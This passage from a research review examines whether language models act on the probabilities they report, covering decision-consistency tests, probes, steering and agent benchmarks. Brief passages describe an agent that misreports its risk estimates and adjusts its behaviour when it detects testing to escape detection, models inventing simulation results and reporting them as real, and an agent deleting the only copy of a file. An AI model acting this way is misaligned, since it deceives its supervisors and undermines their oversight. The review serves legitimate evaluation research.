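Pal and colleagues also asked whether more accurate or better-calibrated models are more consistent. When they measured beliefs by token probabilities, better-calibrated models tended to bet further from their own beliefs, with rank correlations of −0.46 under the linear rule and −0.25 under the logarithmic one. If this held generally, good calibration on a test would not reassure us about how an agent will act.

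But with only seven models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.79, positive or negative, to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. None of the correlations for betting or for defending answers is close to that. With written probabilities, the correlations between calibration and betting become slightly positive, at 0.25 and 0.11. The researchers also measured calibration on a different set of 127 older questions, because the newer ones had no outcomes yet. The data are compatible with calibration helping, hurting or making no difference.

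Only the correlations for belief updating pass the threshold. Models that kept closer to Bayes' theorem also diagnosed diabetes more accurately and were better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.96 in both cases. Part of each correlation is expected because all three measures use the same revised belief, so a model that gives a wildly wrong estimate after seeing the full record will score badly on each.

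## Whether a model's reported beliefs guide what it does

The wrong-side bets in the betting experiment count as mismatches only if premise 2 holds and reported beliefs normally guide what models do. One school of philosophy treats this condition as part of what it means to believe something.

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. A realist thinks that having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, in that it is a fact about what is inside the person, and observers can make good guesses about it. An interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent. Goldstein and Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote, apply the interpretationist view to language models. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

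The agent clearing disk space might delete some files it rates at 30% and keep others, and do the same at 2% and at 90%, with no pattern. We then couldn't use its reports to predict its actions. Wilder says that an agent this disordered doesn't hold beliefs, so none of its deletions can contradict one. This is a puzzle for the safety argument, because enough inconsistency would remove the mismatch between belief and action without making the agent seem any safer.

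Predictable behavior isn't enough to show that an agent has a belief either. If an agent deletes every file, we can predict that it will delete the next one, and adding that it believes the files are duplicates doesn't improve the prediction.

A mismatch therefore requires the agent's actions to follow some pattern, which can happen in two ways. The agent may usually act on its reports, with occasional exceptions. Or it may consistently act on a different number, as when it reports a 30% risk but always acts as if the risk were 5%. An interpretationist would say that this second agent believes the risk is 5% and misreports it. Both kinds of mismatch would mislead a supervisor who relied on the reports, so either can support the safety argument.

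There is probably no precise limit to how many exceptions an agent can make before it stops having the belief. Curry (2020) argues in *Interpretivism and norms* that people attribute beliefs by many different standards, so interpretationists should accept some indeterminacy. Other researchers look beyond how well attributing a belief predicts behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, and some researchers try to decode beliefs from a model's activations. The studies below use only what models write and choose.

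### Two tests that need no payoffs

Yamin and colleagues propose two conditions that a reported belief should meet if it guides action. The first is sufficiency, meaning that the report should contain all the information the model has about the fact in question.

Take 100 patients whom a model gives a 20% chance of heart disease, and suppose that 20 of them have it. Asked separately for a diagnosis, the model calls 40 of them ill and 60 healthy. If the 20% summarises all that the model knows, its diagnoses can't separate the ill from the healthy within this group, and about 8 of the 40 and 12 of the 60 will be ill. Now suppose that 14 of the 40 are ill and only 6 of the 60. The model evidently used information about these patients that it left out of its report. With θ = 1 for a patient who is ill, *p* for the reported probability and *a* for the action, sufficiency requires

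P(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = P(θ = 1 | *p*)

An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random would pass the test, because neither its reports nor its actions depend on who is ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore add monotonicity, which requires that as the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift steadily towards actions better suited to an ill patient.

Neither condition requires the experimenter to know what the model wants. Let *u*(*a*, θ) be the value the model places on taking action *a* when the truth is θ. Then

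expected value of *a* = (1 − *p*) *u*(*a*, 0) + *p* *u*(*a*, 1) = *u*(*a*, 0) + *p* *d*(*a*)

where *d*(*a*) = *u*(*a*, 1) − *u*(*a*, 0) is how much better the action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. Only *p* differs from patient to patient. If two patients have the same *p*, every action has the same expected value for both, whatever the values of *u* are. The model may still choose with some randomness, but the randomness will be unrelated to who is ill. That gives sufficiency.

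Monotonicity comes from the last term. When *p* rises, actions with a high *d* gain the most. If *q*(*a* | *p*) is the share of the time that the model takes action *a* at belief *p*, then the average

*m*(*p*) = Σ *q*(*a* | *p*) *d*(*a*)

should rise with *p*, or at least never fall. With only two actions, this just means that the model diagnoses illness more often as its estimate goes up. Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, and they don't know how the model values deferring. So they sort the reports into five groups from low to high and search for any values of *d*, scaled from 0 to 1, that make *m* rise from each group to the next. The score is the smallest of these steps under the most favourable values. A negative score means that no preferences of this kind could account for the choices.

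The derivation assumes that the model's preferences depend only on the action and the truth, not on other details of the patient. But a model might prefer to diagnose older patients and also underestimate how much age raises the risk. Its diagnoses would then contain information about the truth that its reports lacked, even though the reports were honest. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation because preferences that could vary from patient to patient would explain any behaviour.

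Leaving the payoffs open also limits what the tests can show. They can show that a report carries the information that guides the action, but not that the action was right given the report and the user's goal. Suppose that the agent clearing disk space deletes every file it rates below 50% and keeps the rest, although the stated payoffs put the cut-off at 10%. It would still satisfy monotonicity and could satisfy sufficiency, because 50% would be the right cut-off under other payoffs.

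### Sixteen pairings of model and diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical tasks. Two used real patient records to diagnose structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used simulated children with a fever or persistent crying, drawn from probability models that a paediatric specialist had built. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 patients per task, with five repetitions.

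All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. In each, the model's action carried some statistically detectable information about the patient's true condition beyond the probability it reported.

The researchers trained one predictor to guess who was ill from the model's report alone, and another from both the report and the model's action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, along with the average monotonicity score.

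| Model | Average error reduction | Range over the four tasks | Average monotonicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.9% to 9.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −3.5% to 22.4% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −0.1% to 18.4% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 5.0% to about 30% | 0.074 |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, and on average they are. Adding the action brought an improvement clearly distinguishable from zero in only half of the 16 pairings, so the unanimous failure on the stricter statistical test makes the problem look worse than it is. Heart disease is an exception, because adding the action reduced the error for all four models, by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek. A doctor who saw only the probabilities would have missed useful information that the models had used.

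The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 pairings passed strictly, meaning the choices clearly shifted in the right direction at every step where they changed. In another six, including all four on diabetes, the choices may not have shifted at some step. The only violation, Llama on fever, was tiny, at −0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Llama also had the highest monotonicity score of any pairing, 0.266 on crying, but adding its actions to its reports still improved the predictions by 11%. So a report can reliably influence a model's choices without including everything that affects them.

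### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a single reported probability as one imperfect measurement among several of a model's belief, whereas the tests above treat it as the belief itself. They reason that if a model has a belief about a patient, that belief should show up in every related answer.

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolves in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting which condition of a social-science experiment would score higher. Each domain had 500 cases, and each case had 16 separate prompts. They used three prompts to elicit the probability, one each as a number, a range and a phrase such as "somewhat likely". They used the other 13 to elicit decisions, one with no stated payoffs and 12 that combined the four thresholds with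 the three wordings described earlier.

For each case, the statistical model assumes one latent belief *z* between 0 and 1. The number that the language model writes should scatter around *z*. The chance that it says yes to decision *j* depends on *z* through

log-odds of yes = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × log-odds of *z*

where the log-odds of a probability *x* is log [*x* / (1 − *x*)]. The fit chooses α and β for each of the decisions, with β always positive, so a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely. Yes and no are equally likely where the right-hand side is zero, and that value of *z* is the model's effective threshold. A large β makes the change around the threshold sharp. With a threshold of 10% and a β of 3, for instance, the language model would recommend screening about 10% of the time when *z* is 5%, and 92% of the time when *z* is 20%.

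These restrictions matter because a single number could encode any behaviour if the curves were flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second latent number for each case. Neither noticeably improved the predictions, which suggests that one number is enough for these tasks.

They fitted the curves on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they estimated *z* from the three probability answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly ordered two cases in which the model's actual answers differed. Guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and the scores broadly rose with general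 capability.

The strongest models also remained predictable in conditions that had not been used to fit the curves. Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on two domains and two wordings, then predicted decisions in the remaining domain under the remaining wording. Concordance was still close to 1 for the best models, but predictions for the weaker ones became considerably less accurate. Someone who knew how one of the best models acts on its beliefs about kidney patients could therefore predict fairly well how it would bet on werewolves.

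The most useful result for the "small errors" reply is that, with the best models, the numerical probability a supervisor would normally see recovered, on its own, over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. They measured performance as concordance above the 0.5 that guessing gives. For example, if all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.95, the probability alone would give about 0.91. Weak models' reports summarized their latent beliefs much less well, and those beliefs were less closely tied to their actions.

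Finally, Smolin and Wilder compared each model's effective threshold with the one that the payoffs in the prompt called for, which they could do because the latent belief is on the same scale as the written probability. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same risk when it was worded differently. The strongest models largely lacked these framing effects, and their thresholds were close to the instructed ones. This is the evidence that bears on the disk-space agent, since an agent that deleted files at 30% when the payoffs called for 10% would fail this comparison.

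This coherence may not extend to other settings. All of the prompts told the model to reason before answering, and four of the 12 decisions with stated payoffs gave it an explicit rule, such as to screen if the probability is at least 10%. A model can apply that rule simply by following instructions, writing down an estimate and comparing it with 10%. The bets and error costs are better evidence because the model had to work out the threshold itself. Agents in the middle of a long task seldom get a prompt that lays out the decision so clearly.

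Reports and decisions could also agree because both respond to the same patient record. A model may give an 80-year-old with high blood pressure a high estimate and recommend screening without basing the recommendation on the estimate. Smolin and Wilder claim only that the latent belief predicts behaviour, which is enough for an interpretationist. To show that the estimate causes the decision, an experimenter would have to change the estimate while keeping the record the same.

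### How much this helps the "small errors" reply

For one-off yes-or-no questions, the reply looks right about the best models. Their reports contain most of what guides their decisions, and they follow stated payoffs closely. The trend with capability also suggests that Pal and colleagues, who tested older models, would find fewer mismatches today, but nobody has quite shown this. Smolin and Wilder offered bets at fixed odds, with no crowd forecast, so a recent model could pass their test and still bet on the wrong side of a market price.

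The evidence that supports premise 2 largely weakens premise 1. The models whose reports best capture their beliefs also act on those beliefs most reliably. It is doubtful that the weakest models have much of a belief for their actions to contradict. The argument best fits models between these two groups, whose reports and decisions clearly share a latent belief but which apply different thresholds to equivalent problems.

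Both studies measured typical behaviour, so they provide little evidence about rare failures. Smolin and Wilder kept about 100 cases per domain for testing, with 13 decisions per case, or roughly 1,300 decisions per model and domain. If a model acted against its belief once in a thousand decisions, the researchers would expect to see about one instance and couldn't distinguish it from ordinary noise.

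A model's actions also match its reported beliefs less closely when the two come from different runs. Smolin and Wilder tested two of their models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, by using answers given after one passage of reasoning to predict answers given after another passage about the same case. These predictions were better than chance but generally worse than predictions made within a single passage, sometimes much worse. A supervisor who asks a fresh copy of an agent for its estimate therefore learns less than one who asks the copy that is about to act.

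Both studies also tested only one-off decisions about unknowns with two possible values, such as ill or healthy. An agent repairing a server may have to weigh six possible causes of a fault, and a single number can't represent its beliefs about them. Yamin and colleagues' theory covers unknowns with more than two values, but their experiments don't.

Deliberate misreporting is a more serious gap. Suppose an agent divides every estimate by ten before reporting it, so that 30% becomes 3% and 60% becomes 6%. The agent badly understates every risk but passes both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. Its report is still sufficient, because an observer who knows the rule can recover the true estimate, and its choices still shift steadily as the reported number rises. Smolin and Wilder's comparison of thresholds would expose the agent, because it would seem to act at 1% when told to act at 10%. But an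 agent that detected that it was being tested could adjust its decisions to fit its false reports, and neither method would catch it. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deception by a sophisticated enough agent. This evidence is therefore reassuring about honest error, but we can learn almost nothing from it about models that mislead deliberately.

### Choices that a model never wrote down

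Some experiments make models look far less stable. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* tracked the secret object throughout the game of twenty questions described earlier. The object was one of ten numbers or one of ten named things. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, which object it had picked.

GPT-4o changed its answer in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% of turns with named things, and it changed at least once in every game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer in every turn with numbers but in only 12% of turns with named things. Letting models reason first helped in some cases and made the problem worse in others. Yet GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers during the games never contradicted one another, so a player would have noticed nothing wrong.

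The paper finds that the model's secret pick drifted unless the researchers wrote it into the conversation. This does not show that the models' beliefs are unstable, because a secret pick is not a belief about the world and has to be stored somewhere. With no record in the conversation, the model may never have made a lasting choice and may simply have named something that fitted the answers so far. An interpretationist would say that the model had no hidden choice to abandon. A kidney patient's record, by contrast, stays in the prompt, and a model can form much the same estimate from it each time.

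The results are compatible, but they suggest that supervisors should treat an agent's reports about facts differently from its reports about its intentions. An agent's estimate that a file is the only copy may be fairly reliable if the evidence is in its context. But when asked "which files do you intend to delete?", the agent may decide on the spot, and then there is no reason to expect its later actions to match its answer unless the answer stays in its context.

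Models may also be poor at predicting their own behaviour. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) asked a model to state the probabilities of its own choices in a study of consumer demand. The stated probabilities differed from those implied by its actual choices and produced a markedly different demand curve. A model could estimate the outside world well and still predict its own actions badly.

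### Beliefs that don't fit together

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, raise a different objection, that models don't revise their beliefs as probability theory requires. They measure the "information processing gap", the distance between a model's revised belief and the one Bayes' theorem gives. Some ways of taking in the evidence produced nearly Bayesian revisions, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned heuristic.

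The heuristic often performed better than the exact calculation. Bayes' theorem gives accurate estimates only if the probabilities put into it are accurate, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilistic picture of the world was wrong. For diabetes, Pal and colleagues found that the exact calculation did better for most models, perhaps because those models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. A departure from Bayes' theorem therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has made its estimate worse.

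A model's probability estimates can be inconsistent with one another and still guide its actions. Yamin and colleagues tested their models for this kind of inconsistency as well as giving them the decision tests. For example, if half of similar patients smoke, and a model estimates a 30% risk for a patient who smokes and 10% for one who doesn't, it should estimate 20% when it doesn't know whether the patient smokes. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a predictor trained on the true probabilities did, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

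Incoherence still makes a report harder to use, because the model may act on an estimate that the supervisor never asked for. How often incoherence arises depends on how people ask. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for sets of probabilities that would let a bookmaker make a "Dutch book", a combination of bets on which the model would lose money whatever happened. For instance, if a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, it should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that will return exactly $1.

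When they asked for each probability in a separate conversation, most sets of probabilities allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked for all of them in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates measure how often the probabilities conflict, not by how much, so in principle a pair that adds up to 101% counts as a failure just as one that adds up to 150% does. This way of counting may help explain how Smolin and Wilder could predict decisions so well from answers that they, too, had collected separately.

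Models revised their beliefs much better when they could reason and use tools. Filbry and colleagues had models identify fictional proteins from a series of measurements and gave them every probability they needed. Without reasoning, the models were far from the correct answer after only a few measurements. With reasoning, recent models came very close to it, and their mistakes were mostly in arithmetic. In a harder version, where the exact calculation was impossible, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed a simulation but had no way to run one. Models in that position sometimes made up simulation results and reported them as real. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

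## Where the step from belief to action fails

Comparing a model's reports with its decisions can show that the two disagree, but not why. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file may never have worked out that no backup exists, or it may have worked this out and then ignored it when choosing what to do. To tell these failures apart, some researchers have a model write out its reasoning before it acts, and others decode estimates from its internal activations.

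### A rule that the model worked out and then ignored

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports an early measurement of the knowing-doing gap, using bandit problems. In these problems, a player chooses among several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and has 50 presses to get the highest total, so it has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

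A standard rule for this, called the upper confidence bound, gives each button a score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is how many of them were on this button. The player presses the button with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player knows little about. It is infinite for a button the player has never pressed, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

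Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write down the rule, compute the scores and act on them, in 64 problems of 50 steps each. They counted the working as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, because the model got the logarithms and square roots only roughly right. By that standard, 87% of the working was correct. But even with correct working, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. It pressed the "greedy" button, the one with the highest score among those already tried, 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.)

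The greedy button can differ from the right one only while some buttons remain untried, so the 58% are all cases where the model should have tried a new button but pressed one it had already tried. The failure is narrow, since the model came close to matching the rule's performance when Schmied and colleagues made it try every button first.

One response, printed in full, makes the failure harder to classify. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The press followed from the model's conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted its scores, so this could be belief incoherence as easily as a mismatch between belief and action.

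Weaker models may not reason correctly in the first place. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a three-button version of the test on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps. When its reasoning was correct, the model acted on it 41.6% of the time.

Two other explanations of the gap don't fit Gemma's failures well. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that a model may know the right policy but be unable to follow it when the policy requires random choices, but the bandit rule doesn't require any. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet a stronger stated intention to explore didn't lead to more novel choices. The paper attributes this to a lack of ability, because stronger intentions did lead to more novel choices once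 the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. But Gemma had already given the untried buttons an infinite score, so it didn't need help finding them.

### Reading an estimate from inside the model

A language model has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token of the prompt, and it updates these lists layer by layer. It uses the last token's list to compute the next token, and researchers often train probes on that list.

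For the agent clearing disk space, an experimenter would collect activations from thousands of disks, knowing in each case whether a second copy of the file existed. The probe would be

probability that no other copy exists = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each number in it, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The experimenter chooses *w* and *b* to fit the known cases and then tests the probe on new disks. If it does well there, the activations contain information about whether the file is the only copy.

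A probe tests only what information is present in the activations, but researchers can also use its weights *w* to change the activations, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes. In activation steering, they replace the activations *h* with *h* + *cw* while the model is running, where *c* sets the strength of the change. A positive *c* makes the activations look more like those of an agent that has found no backup. If the agent now keeps the file, that direction influences its choice. If its choice doesn't change, the probe may have found information that the agent doesn't use.

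### Games in which the models could have earned more

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied both techniques to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three games with hidden information: a repeated game with two moves, A and B, and a table of payoffs; a simple form of poker with one private card per player; and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide this. The models were told to give only a move, without written reasoning.

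The researchers trained probes to estimate facts that the models couldn't see, such as an opponent's card or how often the opponent played A. In four cases out of five, the probe was more accurate than the answer the model gave when asked. The exception was the secret word, for which they couldn't train an ordinary probe. The comparison favours the probes because they learned from many earlier games what to expect of an opponent, while the model could use only the current game.

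For the two-move game, Sobotka and colleagues also calculated what a player would earn by acting on the decoded belief. Suppose A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B earns 5 either way. If the probe's estimate is a 70% chance that the opponent plays A, the expected score for A is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points. That is more than the 5 points for B, so A is the best response.

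Playing this way would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure overstates the problem because the researchers scored a model by the probability it gave each move. A model that put 99% on the right move would still score slightly lower than one that always chose it.

The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance from random play to the best possible play. If every mistake were equally harmful, this would mean choosing the better move about 67% of the time. Acting on the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining gain, bringing the total to about 97.5%. The bandit results include no such measure. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a supply-chain benchmark, criticises earlier evidence for the knowing-doing gap because it can't measure how much the failure reduces performance.

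But not all of Llama's loss comes from failing to use a belief. Because the payoffs were random, in about half of the games one move is better whatever the opponent does. The example printed in the paper is such a game, with B earning at least 7.9 points and A at most 4.4. A model that picks A there has failed to compare the payoffs, and no belief about the opponent would have helped. The published figures don't separate these games from those in which the belief matters.

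The failure was partly due to a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but gave B a much lower and more variable probability when B was the best response. When the researchers swapped the order in which the prompt listed the moves, the bias followed the letter A, not the first position. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably raise the payoffs.

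Steering showed that the decoded belief had a small influence on the models' moves. The researchers pushed a model's activations towards those associated with a different kind of opponent, then compared its play with how it played when it really faced that opponent. In the two-move game, steering brought the two closer together in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it did no better than chance. Probes could still decode the belief in the last layers, so the information hadn't disappeared before the models chose.

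Sobotka and colleagues used stated beliefs for closed models because outsiders can't access those models' activations. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by acting on its stated beliefs in 8.5% of games with two moves to choose from and 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before choosing, mostly lost the preference for a particular letter, so much of the open models' trouble may come from having to answer immediately. Smolin and Wilder, who found close agreement between beliefs and decisions in the best models, told every model to reason first.

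### Beliefs that fall behind the evidence

The models also had trouble forming the beliefs they were supposed to act on. In one version of the two-move game, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to work out which one it was facing. If one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, then each time the opponent plays A, the model should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28, or 2.25, however long the game has lasted.

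Llama's internal belief moved by about the right amount early in the game, but too little later. Sobotka and colleagues measured this for all three models by correlating the actual changes in log-odds with those that Bayes' theorem requires, as Imran and colleagues had done. For internal beliefs, the correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-move game, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Stated beliefs deteriorated too, including those of the closed models, but more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

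Some of this decline could be harmless. Near certainty, the odds can double while the probability only rises from 98% to 99%. A change that small may not register on a probe, and it disappears if the model rounds its answers. The correlation would fall, but the best move would usually stay the same. If the decline is real, an agent that has been working for hours may act consistently on an outdated estimate, which would be a false belief rather than a mismatch between belief and action.

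### Needing a calculator and calling one

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied how agents decide whether to answer directly or call a tool, a choice they make constantly. They tested four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator available, and 817 factual questions, with a search tool available. They first had each model answer every question ten times without a tool, and counted the tool as necessary for a question if the model got it wrong even once.

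The models' choices disagreed with this standard in 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. Most of Qwen3-8B's disagreements were unnecessary calculator calls, which it made in 38% of all problems. Llama 3.2 3B more often failed to call the calculator when it needed to, in 39%. The unnecessary calls are doubtful examples of a mismatch between belief and action, because the study sets no penalty for a call and checking an easy sum does little harm.

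Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both often worked, although the first was weaker on factual questions. They then compared the directions of the two probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a model's internal representation of the need led it to call the tool, the directions should be similar. They were partly similar in some middle layers, but the similarity was close to 0 in the late layers at the last token, where the model chooses its next word. In the final layer of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

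This is weaker evidence than it seems. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and probes trained on labels that often disagree will have different weights. Different directions can also carry much the same information. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) classified medical errors with two clearly different sets of directions and got almost identical accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%.

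Cheng and colleagues got better evidence by tracing individual questions. In most of the errors, the first probe correctly identified whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe's confidence was high.

Cheng and colleagues also steered the models along the direction that predicted a call, which corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong choices. They didn't steer along the direction for the need for a call, arguing that nothing in a model's output directly reveals what it recognises. But they could have done so and checked whether the calls changed, much as Sobotka and colleagues did with moves in a game. Without that test, the evidence that the models recognise the need is correlational, as they acknowledge.

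When the models were asked before answering whether they needed the tool, their replies had a correlation of at most 0.23 with actual need. Yet they mostly acted on what they had said. On arithmetic, their tool calls contradicted their replies in only 2–20% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B said that it needed no help with any of the factual questions and never searched. In these models, the internal signal was more accurate than the stated belief but had less effect on the action.

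### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

One objection to these studies is that a probe can find information the model never uses, so the model doesn't necessarily believe a fact that researchers can decode. The activations of the agent clearing disk space might contain traces of every file name it has read. A probe trained on thousands of disks could learn to combine those traces into an estimate that the agent never formed.

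Research on tool use gives some support to this objection. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) decoded the need for a tool very accurately in six models, which is the basis for the claim in its title. But *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that a separate program that saw only the user's request could identify the right tool about as well as a readout of the model's activations. In Qwen3-8B, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) could distinguish two kinds of request from layer 1, while a clear preference for making a call appeared only at layer 27. Information available so early probably reflects the wording of the request more than any judgement about what to do. Similarly, a probe for "needs a calculator" may mostly detect long sums.

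In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They used a second network to break the model's activations into 16,384 features, then removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13–27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The probe evidently used a mixture of information that affected the model's answers and information that had little effect on them.

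Sobotka and colleagues reply that their main result doesn't depend on this. They define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover, whether or not the model uses it. Their payoff comparison doesn't change the activations, so the lost points are real regardless of what the probe detects. They add that every part of the network that reads the activations first computes a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, so the model can access the information.

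This reply shows that the models played worse than they could have, but not that they acted against a belief. As a check, the researchers trained a similar predictor on the payoffs and the record of past moves, without using the language model. It did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so Llama must have computed some of the information about type that the probe read. But it was nearly as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played each move, and the payoff figures are based on that estimate. The estimate is little more than a count of past moves. A player who counted the moves and calculated the best response would also have beaten Llama, so the payoff figures don't show that Llama had made an estimate and ignored it.

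The models could also play well when the probes recovered little about the opponent's type. In the hardest version of the task with two types of opponent, where the probes were least able to decode the type, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the payoffs and past moves, without first working out the type. An interpretationist would hesitate to call the decoded estimate a belief, because it is a poor guide to what the model does.

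The objection doesn't apply when the model states the belief itself. Gemma wrote down its scores before ignoring them, and Sobotka and colleagues found that the open models also earned less than they would have by acting on their stated beliefs. A gap between a decoded belief and an action is harder for a supervisor to notice, because the action may fit what the agent reported.

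## How mismatches build up or cancel over many steps

Most of the experiments so far tested single decisions or short games. Premise 3 is about sequential tasks, which can have dozens of steps. Over that many steps, a mismatch that is rare at any one step could spoil a large share of tasks, or the agent could notice it and correct it easily.

### Ordering stock for 26 weeks

The supply-chain benchmark *STOCKTAKE* tracks what a model believes and what it does over a long task. The model handles ordering for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep total cost down. It starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Shipping a unit through the Suez Canal normally costs about $4 and takes three weeks, while flying one in costs $15 and takes a week. Every sale missed for lack of stock costs $20, and every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

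Six things can go wrong: demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the canal. The model mostly has to infer their state from weekly symptoms, such as how many days ships wait for a berth. Some symptoms are ambiguous. For example, the first week of a canal closure looks exactly like a false alarm. The model must write a rationale with each order, and another model, GPT-5 mini, records which of the six the first model named as a current problem. So the benchmark measures the model's belief as a written diagnosis, without a probability.

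Deb and Krishnan, who built the benchmark, compare each run with two reference policies. The floor policy ignores the symptoms and tops up the stock on hand and in transit to about 93 units every week. The oracle policy has only the information the agent has. It uses Bayes' theorem to estimate the state of each hidden factor, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes whichever action costs least across them. Deb and Krishnan criticise an earlier benchmark, *RetailBench* (2026), for using a reference policy with information the agent lacks, because that difference alone can make the agent fall short of the policy.

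The score is

skill = (cost of floor − cost of agent) / (cost of floor − cost of oracle)

Each of the 50 scenarios has its disruptions fixed in advance, so every policy faces the same ones. In the seed 1 scenario, the floor cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was therefore 562 / 2,169, or 0.26, meaning it saved about a quarter as much as the oracle did relative to the floor. A negative score means the agent would have done better to ignore the symptoms.

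### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

| Model | Disruptions named | Average delay in naming them | Average skill | Scenarios in which it beat the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were about equally good at naming disruptions, and the two with the lowest skill were slightly faster than the rest. DeepSeek's below-zero average skill is a little misleading. It beat the floor in most scenarios and had a median skill of 0.15, so a minority of very expensive runs pulled the average down.

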